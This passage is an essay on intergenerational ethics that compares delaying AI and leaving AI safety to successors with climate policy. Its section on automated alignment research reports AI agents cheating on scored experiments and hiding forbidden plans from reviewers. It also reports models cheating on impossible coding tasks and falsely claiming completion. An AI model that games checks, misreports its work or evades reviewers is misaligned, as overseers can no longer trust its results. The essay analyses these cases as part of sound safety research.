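In *Analyzing the Moral Value of Unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) doubts that concern for the future supports delaying AI as clearly as most advocates of delay believe. He considers three moral perspectives. For people now alive, a long delay is bad because they may die before the benefits arrive. From a total utilitarian perspective, which counts the well-being of every conscious being, AI systems might matter as much as the people they replaced. Barnett thinks a long delay is clearly good only from the third perspective, which gives special importance to preserving the human species, and he finds that perspective uncompelling.

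An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no successors, whereas AI systems might survive the humans they displaced. In the worked example, if a failed launch left behind conscious AI systems whose lives were worth half as much in total as those of the ten human generations, the threshold for building now would rise from 2.4 to 4.5 per cent. If their lives were worth as much in total, it would return to 50 per cent.

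Nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or, if they were, whether their lives would be good. A small chance of a valuable AI civilisation would change the threshold very little. Barnett's argument also doesn't resolve the conflict between present and later humans, because an AI civilisation would not benefit the people who would otherwise have lived. It does show that someone can care about the distant future without caring which species inhabits it.

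### Whether people would accept the gamble

Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. The living face this choice at the 50 per cent threshold in the example. He models their reluctance with a value for risk aversion taken from health research, which would lower that threshold to 40 per cent. In one version of his model, where the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the same adjustment lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years. This makes the living more careful, but still far less cautious than later generations would want.

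People also care about more than their own survival. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, critics objected that most parents want their children to have good lives and that most people don't want the world to end, even after their own deaths. Bostrom replied that while a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, they may want to hurry for hers. This is a fair reply about relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't apply to unborn descendants, who have no elderly relatives to save by hurrying.

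It is hard to tell how much the living care about such descendants. One critic pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead, and predicted that universal infertility would horrify almost any politician, even if everyone alive could live out a happy life. Other commenters saw little sign of strong concern. Emissions keep rising, birth rates are falling, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues found that people do not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Bostrom added that governments spend far less on the distant future than on present citizens, and leave later taxpayers with large debts.

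Spending and saving are imperfect evidence of how much people care about later generations, because a person who doubts that their savings could affect humanity's survival has no reason to save for it. Even fairly weak concern could lower the risk the living would accept. If they gave each later year only a twentieth of the weight they gave each of their own, the highest risk they would accept in the example would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. Caring half as much about the next unborn generation as about themselves, and not at all about the other nine, would have the same effect. The limit would fall to 2.4 per cent only if they cared about all ten generations as much as themselves.

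The critic who mentioned nuclear waste also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had applied Bostrom's reasoning. If an elixir had a 1 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life, a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise no effect, a risk-neutral generation with 40 years left would take it, because it would raise its expected remaining life to 45.6 years. If ten generations in a row took it and none found that it worked, humanity would have about an 11 per cent chance of surviving them all. This gamble is an example of Gardiner's tyranny of the contemporary. With the risk aversion that Bostrom uses, each generation would refuse the elixir, so the objection is strongest against the simplest version of his model.

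Bostrom told his critics that the interests of existing people are only one part of his moral view, and that he leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written on AI risk, nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and in *Full Speed Ahead* he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. A middle-aged person who thinks the danger is high and that more safety work would reduce it has selfish reasons to want a delay.

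How much the living lose by waiting also depends on how long they wait. If five years of further work removed the danger in the worked example, only about 4 per cent of the living would die before AI arrived, and the others would still get their 80 years. The living would then want to build AI immediately only if the risk was below about 4 per cent. The threshold for the total would also fall, to about 0.2 per cent, so the generations could still disagree about small risks, but at a risk of 10 per cent they would all want to wait.

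People who would die during the five-year delay might not agree to it. The old and sick have less time than the young to wait for a cure. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are poor or near death have less to lose and more to gain. He considers the opposing view that someone who has lived about 70 years has already had a full life, which would favour the young and justify a longer delay. He rejects it because extra years might be much more valuable if AI could restore people to full health.

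### What an agreement among the living leaves out

Two failures can lead people to launch AI too early. Countries or companies may race even though everyone alive would be better off if they all slowed down. This is a commons problem, and a binding agreement could solve it. But people can also launch early because doing so benefits everyone alive, and an agreement among them would not solve that problem.

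Suppose competition between two countries would lead to a launch with a 60 per cent risk of failure. In the worked example, their citizens could then expect 32 years of life, compared with 40 without AI. A treaty that allowed both countries to slow down might halve the risk to 30 per cent and raise the expected years of life to 56. Both governments could truthfully tell their citizens that the treaty had made them better off, and later generations would benefit too. But 30 per cent is more than twelve times the threshold for the total, and people in each later generation would still lose an average of 48 years compared with waiting.

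Gardiner expects this shortfall in climate policy when governments represent only the living. If the two governments presented their treaty as protection for all future generations, it would be a shadow solution.

Some proposals for slowing AI mainly address the commons problem. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level as they approached dangerous systems, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. Inspections would partly assure each side that the other was not cheating, but they would not determine how long the pause should last. If the negotiators considered only their own citizens, they would end the pause when further gains in safety were no longer worth the lives lost by waiting.

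Better safety methods do not necessarily resolve the disagreement. Binder warns that spreading them may not always reduce existential risk, because they can lead selfish actors to take a gamble they would otherwise refuse. In the example, the living would reject AI with a 60 per cent risk of failure but go ahead if a new method reduced the risk to 40 per cent. Humanity would then face a danger that it would otherwise have avoided, at least for the time being.

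If the living lost less by waiting for AI, their interests would be closer to those of their successors. If ordinary medicine raised their remaining years from 40 to 60, the highest risk they would accept in the example would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. Bostrom similarly argues that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI, because most of them would live to see it. Governments could borrow to fund some of this medical research, so that later taxpayers, who benefit from the delay, would bear part of the cost.

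Bostrom describes how a delay could also last too long, even if nobody wanted to give up AI for good. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, they may prefer to wait a few decades. By then a new group will be in charge, with its own reasons to wait. Each cohort avoids the risk of launching AI, and later generations never receive the longer lives that the first cohort meant to prepare for.

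## Leaving AI safety to successors

People who decide not to wait for safer AI can still put off the work of making it safe by building a system now and leaving others to learn how to control it or its more powerful replacements. With climate change, the people left with the problem are usually a later generation. AI developers plan in months and years, so their successors may already be alive, may work for the same company, or may be AIs themselves.

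### Who the successors are

Gardiner's model strictly fits only later generations that do not overlap with the people who made the decision. The safety method described earlier, which keeps AI under control for eighty years and then fails, would leave the problem to those generations.

A new government has more power over its predecessor than a future generation has over the present one. Suppose ministers delay a law on AI testing until after an election. They enjoy the support of a booming industry, while their opponents may have to deal with an accident that testing would have prevented. Voters can then punish the ministers' party, but they are less likely to do so if the accident comes three governments later, when few people remember who delayed the law. Even then, most of the victims will have been alive when the ministers delayed it, so the delay mainly fails to protect present people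 and shifts little harm to future generations.

A developer may also leave safety work to its own future staff. If the company suffers the consequences, this is procrastination, and the company has a self-interested reason to stop. The delay burdens others if the managers and investors who profited have left by the time something goes wrong, or if most of the harm falls outside the company.

Future AI systems are unusual successors because the people who leave them the problem also create them. In Gardiner's model, successors inherit both the work of solving the problem and the harm it causes. AI systems would inherit the work, but people, including the developers, would suffer most of the harm if that work went badly.

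People who delegate work remain responsible for it. In the 2017 essay, Gardiner describes a traditional model in which individuals have duties they can fulfil only together, so they authorise an institution to act in their name. If the institution fails, the responsibility returns to them, and they must repair the institution or find another way. By the same reasoning, a developer that delegated safety research to AI systems could not blame them for a fatal mistake. The public would have a separate complaint if it had never authorised the developer to take the risk.

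### A test for buck-passing

People often have good reasons to postpone a task. A surgeon may delay a child's operation until the child is strong enough to survive it. A landlord who ignores a leaking roof until he has sold the house is passing the buck. Four questions help to tell such cases apart:

- Does the one who postpones keep the benefit?
- Will the successor be better able to act?
- Does the problem grow meanwhile?
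- Can the successor still refuse?

Whether a task becomes easier for a successor depends on both the successor's greater ability and the growth of the problem. Suppose a task takes 100 hours of work today, and better tools alone would cut that by 10 per cent each year. In ten years, the task will take about 57 hours if the problem grows by 5 per cent a year, but about 141 hours if it grows by 15 per cent.

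Even if the cost falls from 100 to 57, waiting is unfair if the successor has to pay it. But if the person who waits sets aside 57 for the work, they save 43 and the successor loses nothing.

The question about refusal is what happens if the successor declines the task. A town can decide not to build a dam if it inherits only the plans, but if it inherits a cracked dam, it has to repair the dam or drain it and lose its water supply.

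### Climate plans that rely on later carbon removal

Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for instance by planting forests or by capturing the gas with machines and storing it underground. Some climate plans let warming exceed a target temporarily, then rely on carbon removal to bring the temperature back down.

In his reply to commentators, Gardiner cites United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates of how much allowing warming to overshoot 1.5°C would reduce the emissions cuts needed by 2035. The world would have to cut emissions by 55 per cent by then to follow a 1.5°C pathway, but by 46 per cent if it let warming overshoot by about 0.3°C and returned to 1.5°C by 2100. To lower the temperature again, people would have to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit.

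Plans that leave carbon removal to successors benefit present emitters, who can make smaller cuts. Successors may be richer and have better technology, but Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, notes that these plans depend on untested technologies to remove extraordinary amounts of carbon dioxide. She counts relying on this promise as a shadow solution. The problem also grows in the meantime, because ice sheets may pass their point of no return while temperatures exceed the target. Successors could refuse to remove the carbon dioxide, but they would then have to live with the warming.

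Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan leaves people forty years from now to remove 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide at $200 a tonne, for a total of $20 trillion. If investments earn 3 per cent a year after inflation, the present generation could cover that by setting aside about $6 trillion today. A government that counts on the removal but sets aside no money leaves its successors to pay for it.

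Some reliance on carbon removal is easier to defend, because certain emissions, such as those from farming and long-distance flights, are very hard to eliminate. Research on removal is also one of Gardiner's back-loaded goods, since people alive now pay for it and later generations benefit. Relying on removal becomes buck-passing when governments use the hope of it as a reason to cut emissions less now.

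Gardiner notes that UNEP doubts whether massive carbon removal is viable, but apparently does not reflect this doubt in its main graphs. He asks for graphs that show the outlook without assuming such removal, and also without other optimistic assumptions at the same time. People could then see how much of the plan depends on their successors.

### Plans to let AI systems solve alignment

A leading proposal for controlling very powerful AI is to have AI systems do more and more of the alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably do what people intend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of having an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

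OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needs a lot of help. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Safety is one of OpenAI's reasons for building an automated researcher, which could work on alignment, help secure critical infrastructure and develop defences against dangerous AI. OpenAI also expects the research to make advanced AI cheaper for everyone. But it admits that it does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

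#### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of the proposal using models made by Anthropic, which employs Kirchner. They chose ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. This continued for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability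 to follow instructions.

The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result. For example, if a model's honesty score rose from 60 to 80 per cent, the method had closed half the gap. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing half the gap on each of two tests gives 0.5, but closing 90 per cent on one and 10 per cent on the other gives 0.3. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero.

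For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on another test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The selected methods reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and spent up to eight hours each on an idea. The humans covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

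The experiment closest to the OpenAI plan used a weaker model to train a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases agents tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as the best for a fault. They caution that the agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a system more intent on high scores could interfere with the tests.

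All of this concerns faults that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They point out that agents have nothing to optimise if a dangerous fault is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for it. Some faults may appear only during days of independent work, which would slow experiments. Alignment could then improve more slowly than the abilities it is meant to control.

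#### Why the assessments could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They describe a chain in which each system helps people decide whether the next one is safe. A convincing but mistaken assessment could lead people to release a system they cannot control.

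Researchers can't safely test a very powerful AI system by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, how it would behave in more dangerous situations, and human judgement about this is often wrong. If developers train AI systems to do this research by rewarding them for human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss.

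AI systems already make misleading claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples. These rates are much higher than the 2.4 per cent in Chen's experiment, but a system cannot succeed honestly at an impossible task.

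A large body of evidence can also be weaker than it looks if every part relies on the same assumption. Suppose an unsafe system has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about 0.1 per cent. But suppose the tests share an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that an unsafe system would pass every test if the assumption were false. The chance then rises to about 10 per cent, even if each test is carried out correctly.

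Errors can also build up along the chain. If each assessment has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in ten steps is about 40 per cent. Scientists usually correct their mistakes through later experiments, but here they might discover a mistake only after a dangerous system has been released.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that its skill carries over to tasks they cannot, or they could break hard judgements into easier parts. With the first approach, it would be hard to know whether the skill had carried over. With the second, some parts would still be hard to judge, and people would have to combine the answers without overlooking assumptions the answers share. The researchers suggest testing both approaches on problems that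 experts can judge but non-experts cannot, so that experts can check the results.

The experiment and the criticism are compatible, since Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. Automation could still help with that research by freeing people to concentrate on it. It could also do harm if success with measurable faults made developers too confident about faults they cannot measure.

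#### Applying the test

Developers collect revenue and investment from more capable systems before anyone knows whether automated safety research will succeed. They keep much of the benefit of going ahead, although a catastrophe would harm them too.

AI systems will probably be better than people at some safety work, as Chen's results suggest. But the ability that makes an AI system a better researcher can also make it, or the system it helps build, harder to control. Carbon removal does not have this difficulty, because a better machine for capturing carbon dioxide does not add more of it to the air. Since the safety problem may grow as AI systems become more capable, waiting for a better researcher helps only if its skill at safety work grows faster than the problem.

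An AI system that developers have trained to do safety research has no real opportunity to refuse it. Whether people can still refuse to build the next system matters more. OpenAI says people decide whether to continue, pause or release. In the summer of 2026, after the security breach by its agents, the company paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

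Later restrictions on its Astra model show a limit of such refusals. In the week after they took effect, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59.2 per cent, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. The switch may have reduced the danger if those models were less capable, but the total amount of training barely fell.

A developer can use AI for safety research without passing the buck if it holds back each more powerful system until people have good reason to trust it. The plan comes much closer to buck-passing when a developer treats future safety research by AI as permission to keep developing more powerful systems now. OpenAI says it will slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough, but competition makes that promise hard to keep.

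### "Others will build it anyway"

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports.

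Anthropic reasoned that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development. Transformer, an AI publication, covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). One objection is that the pledge mattered most when a rival was close, since a company far ahead can pause without losing its position. If several developers were equally advanced and all adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause, however dangerous their systems were.

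Under the old pledge, the company could not continue development while its safety work was unfinished. The new policy lets it continue when competition is close, which leaves the risk with everyone the system could harm. Whether this is justified depends on whether others would soon build similar systems anyway, whether the company's own work speeds them up, and whether its involvement makes the outcome safer.

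"Others will build it anyway" can be true and still be a bad reason for a developer to continue, because the race itself can add risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's system would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's 20 per cent, and that only the first system built matters. If the careful developer stops, the risk is 20 per cent. If it continues and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk is 15 per cent. But if racing makes both developers cut corners and adds 6 percentage points to each system's risk, the risk from continuing is 21 per cent.

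Climate policy has a similar argument. Hourdequin reports that some of her students accept Gardiner's pessimistic diagnosis and conclude, following the legal scholar David Weisbach, that only self-interest can work. She worries that the diagnosis could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Weisbach argues that governments cannot close working power plants early, because people now alive would bear the cost. Gardiner replies that, by Weisbach's own account, existing infrastructure will use up most of the carbon budget for even a 50 per cent chance of staying below 2°C. Anyone who treats the limit on early closures as fixed has in effect abandoned the 2°C target, so Gardiner thinks policy must try to change that limit.

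Policy may likewise have to change the competition between AI developers. A company may be unable to do this alone, but it can support rules that would bind both it and its rivals. If it says competition prevents it from pausing and then opposes such rules, its explanation becomes much less believable.

### Ambivalence and complacency

People can leave problems to later generations without being cynical. Hourdequin thinks many who care about climate change feel moral ambivalence, a conflict between values that they do not know how to rank. They want to protect future generations but also value the comfort and security of their present lives. She describes three ways they tend to settle this conflict in favour of carrying on as before.

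In what one writer calls the handoff approach, a lecturer describes the climate crisis to students, says very little about what to do, and ends by telling them that their generation can solve it. The lecturer may mean to inspire them, but the message is that the people now in power will not act. Someone who gives a frightening talk about AI and ends by hoping that future AI will solve alignment does much the same, but leaves the problem to machines instead of students.

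People also maintain the status quo by preparing the young to fit into it. A professor who fears the AI race may still train students for jobs at the companies competing in it. Finally, people who believe "there is no alternative" can excuse acting against their values on the grounds that change is impossible. People often use "others will build it anyway" as this kind of excuse, though it may also be true.

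Hourdequin wants people with some power to face their own ambivalence, partly because their failure to act leaves the young angry and hopeless. Gardiner agrees with much of this but worries that such self-examination could turn attention inward. He notes that people in a rich country reproduce the status quo from the moment they get out of bed. He thinks working together to change institutions may do more for solidarity than first trying to make one's own life consistent.

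AI can also weaken people's sense of responsibility through ordinary use. Kaas (2024) argues in *The perfect technological storm* that three problems together encourage moral complacency, in which people stop taking responsibility for decisions they make with machines. People cannot see how the machine reached its answer, they trust it too much, and they do not know who is accountable for the result. Kaas thinks this complacency is especially serious when machines replace people in work that needs judgement, because machines calculate very well but lack human moral commitments.

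Unlike Gardiner's storm, this one can occur within a single office in an afternoon, but it could make the handoff to AI researchers more dangerous. Suppose an AI system produces a 400-page safety assessment and a reviewer has two days to check it. She cannot follow every step, but she approves it because the system's previous reports were good and her manager will make the final decision. The manager sees her approval and assumes that someone has checked the reasoning, so the safety check can fail without anyone believing a convenient falsehood about the future.

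### Evidence for a charge of corruption

Almost anyone can accuse an opponent of moral corruption. Gardiner expects some critics of capitalism to say that his analysis encourages corruption by hiding the real cause of the climate crisis. He answers that focusing only on capitalism would itself be a distortion. In the AI debate, a developer could accuse those who urge delay of corruption, since healthy people may easily overlook patients who need new medicines, and an established company may want strict rules because they keep out competitors.

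A person's interest in a conclusion does not make it false, so it is weak evidence by itself. Conduct over time provides better evidence:

- They weaken a standard when it begins to cost them something.
- They claim much more than they have achieved.
- They oppose measures they should support if they believed their own excuse.
- They demand strong proof of unwelcome claims but accept weak proof of convenient ones.

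Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, people sometimes change a standard because they have learned something. The charge is stronger when several signs appear together and all the changes favour the person making them.

Gardiner's argument about the Paris agreement suggests how to judge AI developers' safety work. UNEP defends the agreement partly because projections of future emissions have fallen since 2015. Gardiner thinks the agreement should be judged against its own temperature goals, and that its defenders must show that it caused the improvement. He also compares its results with what leaders would do merely to protect older and richer people, rather than with what would happen if they did nothing. He likens its defenders to a coach who promises to win everything, misses the playoffs and claims credit for beating a few weak teams. An AI developer that promised to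 keep its systems under control would similarly need to show more than a growing number of safety papers, especially if it needed the same research to make its products work.

The case against Anthropic's rewrite is mixed on these criteria. The company weakened its pledge for exactly the situation in which keeping it would hurt the company most. But it published the new rule, which counts against a charge of deception, and its argument about less careful rivals may be right. The evidence of corruption would be stronger if Anthropic refused to pause even with a large lead, or opposed a binding rule that removed the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

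People who want to delay AI until it is safe should also say what evidence of safety would be enough and count the people who may die in the meantime. If they raise the standard whenever researchers meet it, without giving a new reason, they invite the same suspicion as a developer that lowers its standard whenever a model fails.

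## Short-sighted, slow and competing institutions

A developer that weakens a safety pledge, or a government that postpones a law, need not be reasoning corruptly. The institution may be built in a way that makes the right decision very hard to take. Critics often call this short-termism, but the word covers three failures that need different remedies:

- Short-sightedness: an institution gives little or no weight to effects beyond its own horizon, such as the next election.
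- Slowness: an institution cares about a harm but takes longer to respond than the harm takes to develop.
- Rivalry: competitors would accept restraint if it bound them all, but each loses by holding back alone.

Of the three problems, only short-sightedness involves indifference to future people. Everyone in a slow fire brigade may want to save the house, but they still arrive late. Two rival fishing fleets may empty a bay in one season even though both will go hungry the next year. Faster procedures do not help an institution that does not value the result, and concern for the future is not enough if a company would lose its customers by acting on it.

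The failures also look different. A short-sighted government can act quickly when voters will see the benefit, but it neglects distant harm even when restraint would give no rival an advantage. A slow government responds late even to dangers that threaten its own voters. Competing institutions ask for rules that bind everyone and tend to follow them once somebody enforces them.

Gardiner's intergenerational storm depends mainly on short-sightedness. If AI policy fails only because institutions are slow or compete with each other, the result could still be a disaster, but not because one generation exploited the next.

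### Climate promises from Rio to Paris

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate for present and future generations. Developed countries volunteered to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. In his Paris critique, Gardiner counts this pledge as the first of several failures.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for developed countries, averaging 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008–2012. The United States withdrew in 2001, and the others saved the treaty by making concessions to Russia and Japan. Germany and Britain had already made some of the promised cuts in the early 1990s, and the European Union chose its target with those reductions in mind. Countries that missed their targets faced no meaningful penalty, and global emissions kept rising.

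After the Copenhagen conference of 2009, governments went back to voluntary pledges, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 built a permanent system around them. The agreement set the ambitious goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C, but each country writes its own climate plan, which it should strengthen over time. Every five years, countries review their progress together.

Gardiner thinks the Paris Agreement is a shadow solution. In 2004 he listed what a successor to Kyoto would need, including a tightening limit on emissions, participation by every country, strict enforcement linked to trade and security, and a fair division of the burden. He thinks Paris meets these conditions mostly on paper. Negotiators replaced "commitments" with "contributions" and, after a late American objection, changed "shall" to "should" in the passage on developed countries. The compliance committee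 must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the five-yearly review covers only collective progress, so no country is singled out as at fault.

Rivalry could explain much of this weakness, because governments are reluctant to bind themselves if they think others will cheat. Gardiner has better evidence of short-sightedness in the choice of odds used in climate forecasts, which competition did not force on anyone. Analysts usually say the world is "on track" for a temperature if warming has a 50 or 66 per cent chance of staying below it. Just before the Paris conference, the research group Climate Action Tracker estimated that countries' pledges gave a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 2.7°C. Gardiner says that a 90 per cent standard would have drawn attention to 3.6°C instead.

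A stricter standard would have applied to every country without favouring any. Yet neither the analysts nor the governments had to say how good a chance of safety they owed future people. Because the question never came up for a vote, this looks more like the obliviousness Gardiner described in 2017 than a ruthless decision.

Institutions have also been slow to deliver climate finance. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020 but did not reach that sum until 2022. By 2023, the Green Climate Fund, the largest fund distributing such money, had committed $12.8 billion but paid out only $3.6 billion. Much of this money would help people alive now, so the delay mainly wronged the poor among them.

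Gardiner also warns of "unholy alliances" in which rich and poor people alive today both gain at the expense of later generations. In its 2015 climate plan, India's government noted that its people each used energy equivalent to 0.6 tonnes of oil a year, about a third of the world average, and reasonably argued that they needed more to live with dignity. But if rich countries respond by accepting more fossil fuel use instead of helping to pay for clean energy, both sides can call the deal fair and leave the damage to later generations, who had no part in it.

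### UNEP's figures and its defence of Paris

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), its yearly comparison of the world's emissions with the Paris goals, estimated less warming this century than the previous year's report. But changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. The Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) adds that emissions grew by 2.3 per cent in 2024, more than four times the average yearly rate of the 2010s. By September 2025, only 60 countries, which produce 63 per cent of emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035.

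UNEP's next report, in October 2026, was worse:

| Warming by 2100 | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Countries carry out their pledges | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |

In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, one of UNEP's authors, attributes the change to the American withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP now thinks the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. On the best path it considers, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require much larger cuts than countries have promised:

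| Cut in emissions from 2025 levels | Best path | Current pledges |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| By 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

It would also require people to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, equal to roughly eight years of emissions.

UNEP nevertheless argued in 2025 that Paris has not failed, for four reasons: projected emissions have fallen, many countries have pledged to reach net zero, countries now have better systems for governing climate policy and holding one another to account, and renewable energy has spread faster. Gardiner answers each of them. He asks whether Paris caused the fall in projections, and he objects that UNEP's main graph treats current policies as the worst case, although governments can reverse them. The American withdrawal partly supports this objection, since it helped push the estimate for pledges back up within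 a year.

Net zero means people remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit. Most deadlines for reaching it were 30 to 40 years away when governments set them, so present leaders can take the credit and leave the hardest cuts to others. In 2023 UNEP found that most countries had no credible path from their 2030 plans to net zero. Gardiner thinks the Paris system hinders accountability because it rules out the criticism of individual countries that might shame them into doing more.

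Renewable energy is UNEP's best argument. *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports UNEP's finding that, since 2015, renewables have boomed, energy from coal and oil has grown more slowly than projected, and climate policies have cut emissions in many places. Gardiner replies that economic growth has cancelled much of the gain and that fossil fuels still supply over 80 per cent of the world's energy.

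His reply is right about total emissions, but it gives too little weight to how much higher they would have been without renewables. The spread of solar power is also poor evidence against short-sightedness, because the people who build it benefit from the cheap electricity. Costly measures that mainly benefit people later in the century would be better evidence, but countries have taken far fewer of those under the Paris Agreement.

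Supporters of the Paris Agreement also call it a first step, and say that critics should not reject a good agreement for being imperfect. Others had defended Kyoto in the same way, and Gardiner thinks the excuse is no longer credible after thirty years. The limits on what governments will accept are real, but a weak first step helps only if it makes the next one easier. The 2023 review should have led countries to strengthen their plans, but UNEP found little progress over the next two years.

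### Whether this is ordinary diplomacy

Shahar and Schmidtz largely accept Gardiner's account of the Paris Agreement but see nothing exceptional in its failure. Negotiators come under pressure to tie climate policy to other causes, such as trade or global inequality, and nobody can make a powerful country keep its commitments. Leaders also change, so one administration can take credit for a promise and leave a later one to keep or break it. The United States has left the agreement twice, both times under Donald Trump.

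Shahar and Schmidtz place more hope in invention and local reform than in treaties. In 1972, more than 43 per cent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty. Fewer than 10 per cent do today, although no global plan brought about the decline. They also suggest reconsidering nuclear power, which might provide clean energy on a large scale if engineers and regulators can deal with its dangers.

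Their main example of successful diplomacy is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. American manufacturers resisted at first. As they developed good substitutes and faced local rules, they began to demand the same rules for everyone, and European manufacturers came under pressure to accept a treaty. The substitutes had already made agreement easier, though negotiators still had to settle a timetable and address the concerns of poorer countries.

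In the earlier pollution example, a selfish generation would stop polluting only if it bore more than a third of the harm. If a substitute reduced the benefit of polluting from 1 to 0.2, that generation would stop if it bore more than about 7 per cent. Cheap substitutes can therefore protect future people even if those in power remain short-sighted.

Gardiner replies that diplomacy is only one place where the moral storm appears, and is perhaps more a symptom than a cause. He also thinks it would support his analysis if the same pressures explained other failed negotiations. He accepts that someone has to distinguish those failures from ordinary ones, but leaves most of that work to others.

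His reply works better as a defense of the climate change analysis than as a reason to extend it to AI. Weak agreements are common, so a weak agreement on AI would be poor evidence of an intergenerational storm. A government that took its current citizens' safety seriously but ignored comparable harm to future citizens would be stronger evidence.

### Whether markets are to blame

In *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, Fritsch (2026) thinks Gardiner's diagnosis is incomplete without what he calls economic corruption. Governments depend on private companies for investment, jobs and tax revenue, and a company that dislikes a proposed rule can threaten to move elsewhere, hire lobbyists or fund election campaigns. Companies also have short horizons, because one that gives up profit for the sake of later decades may lose its market to a competitor that does not.

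The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf argued that if clean energy costs less than fossil fuel, cutting emissions no longer requires the living to sacrifice for later generations. Fritsch responds with research by Brett Christophers, who found that investors seek profit rather than the cheapest energy, and that fossil fuels often remain more profitable. Government support contributes to those profits. The International Monetary Fund put fossil fuel subsidies at $7 trillion in 2022, about 7 per cent of world output, although most of that sum is the cost of damage that fuel prices leave out, not money that governments pay.

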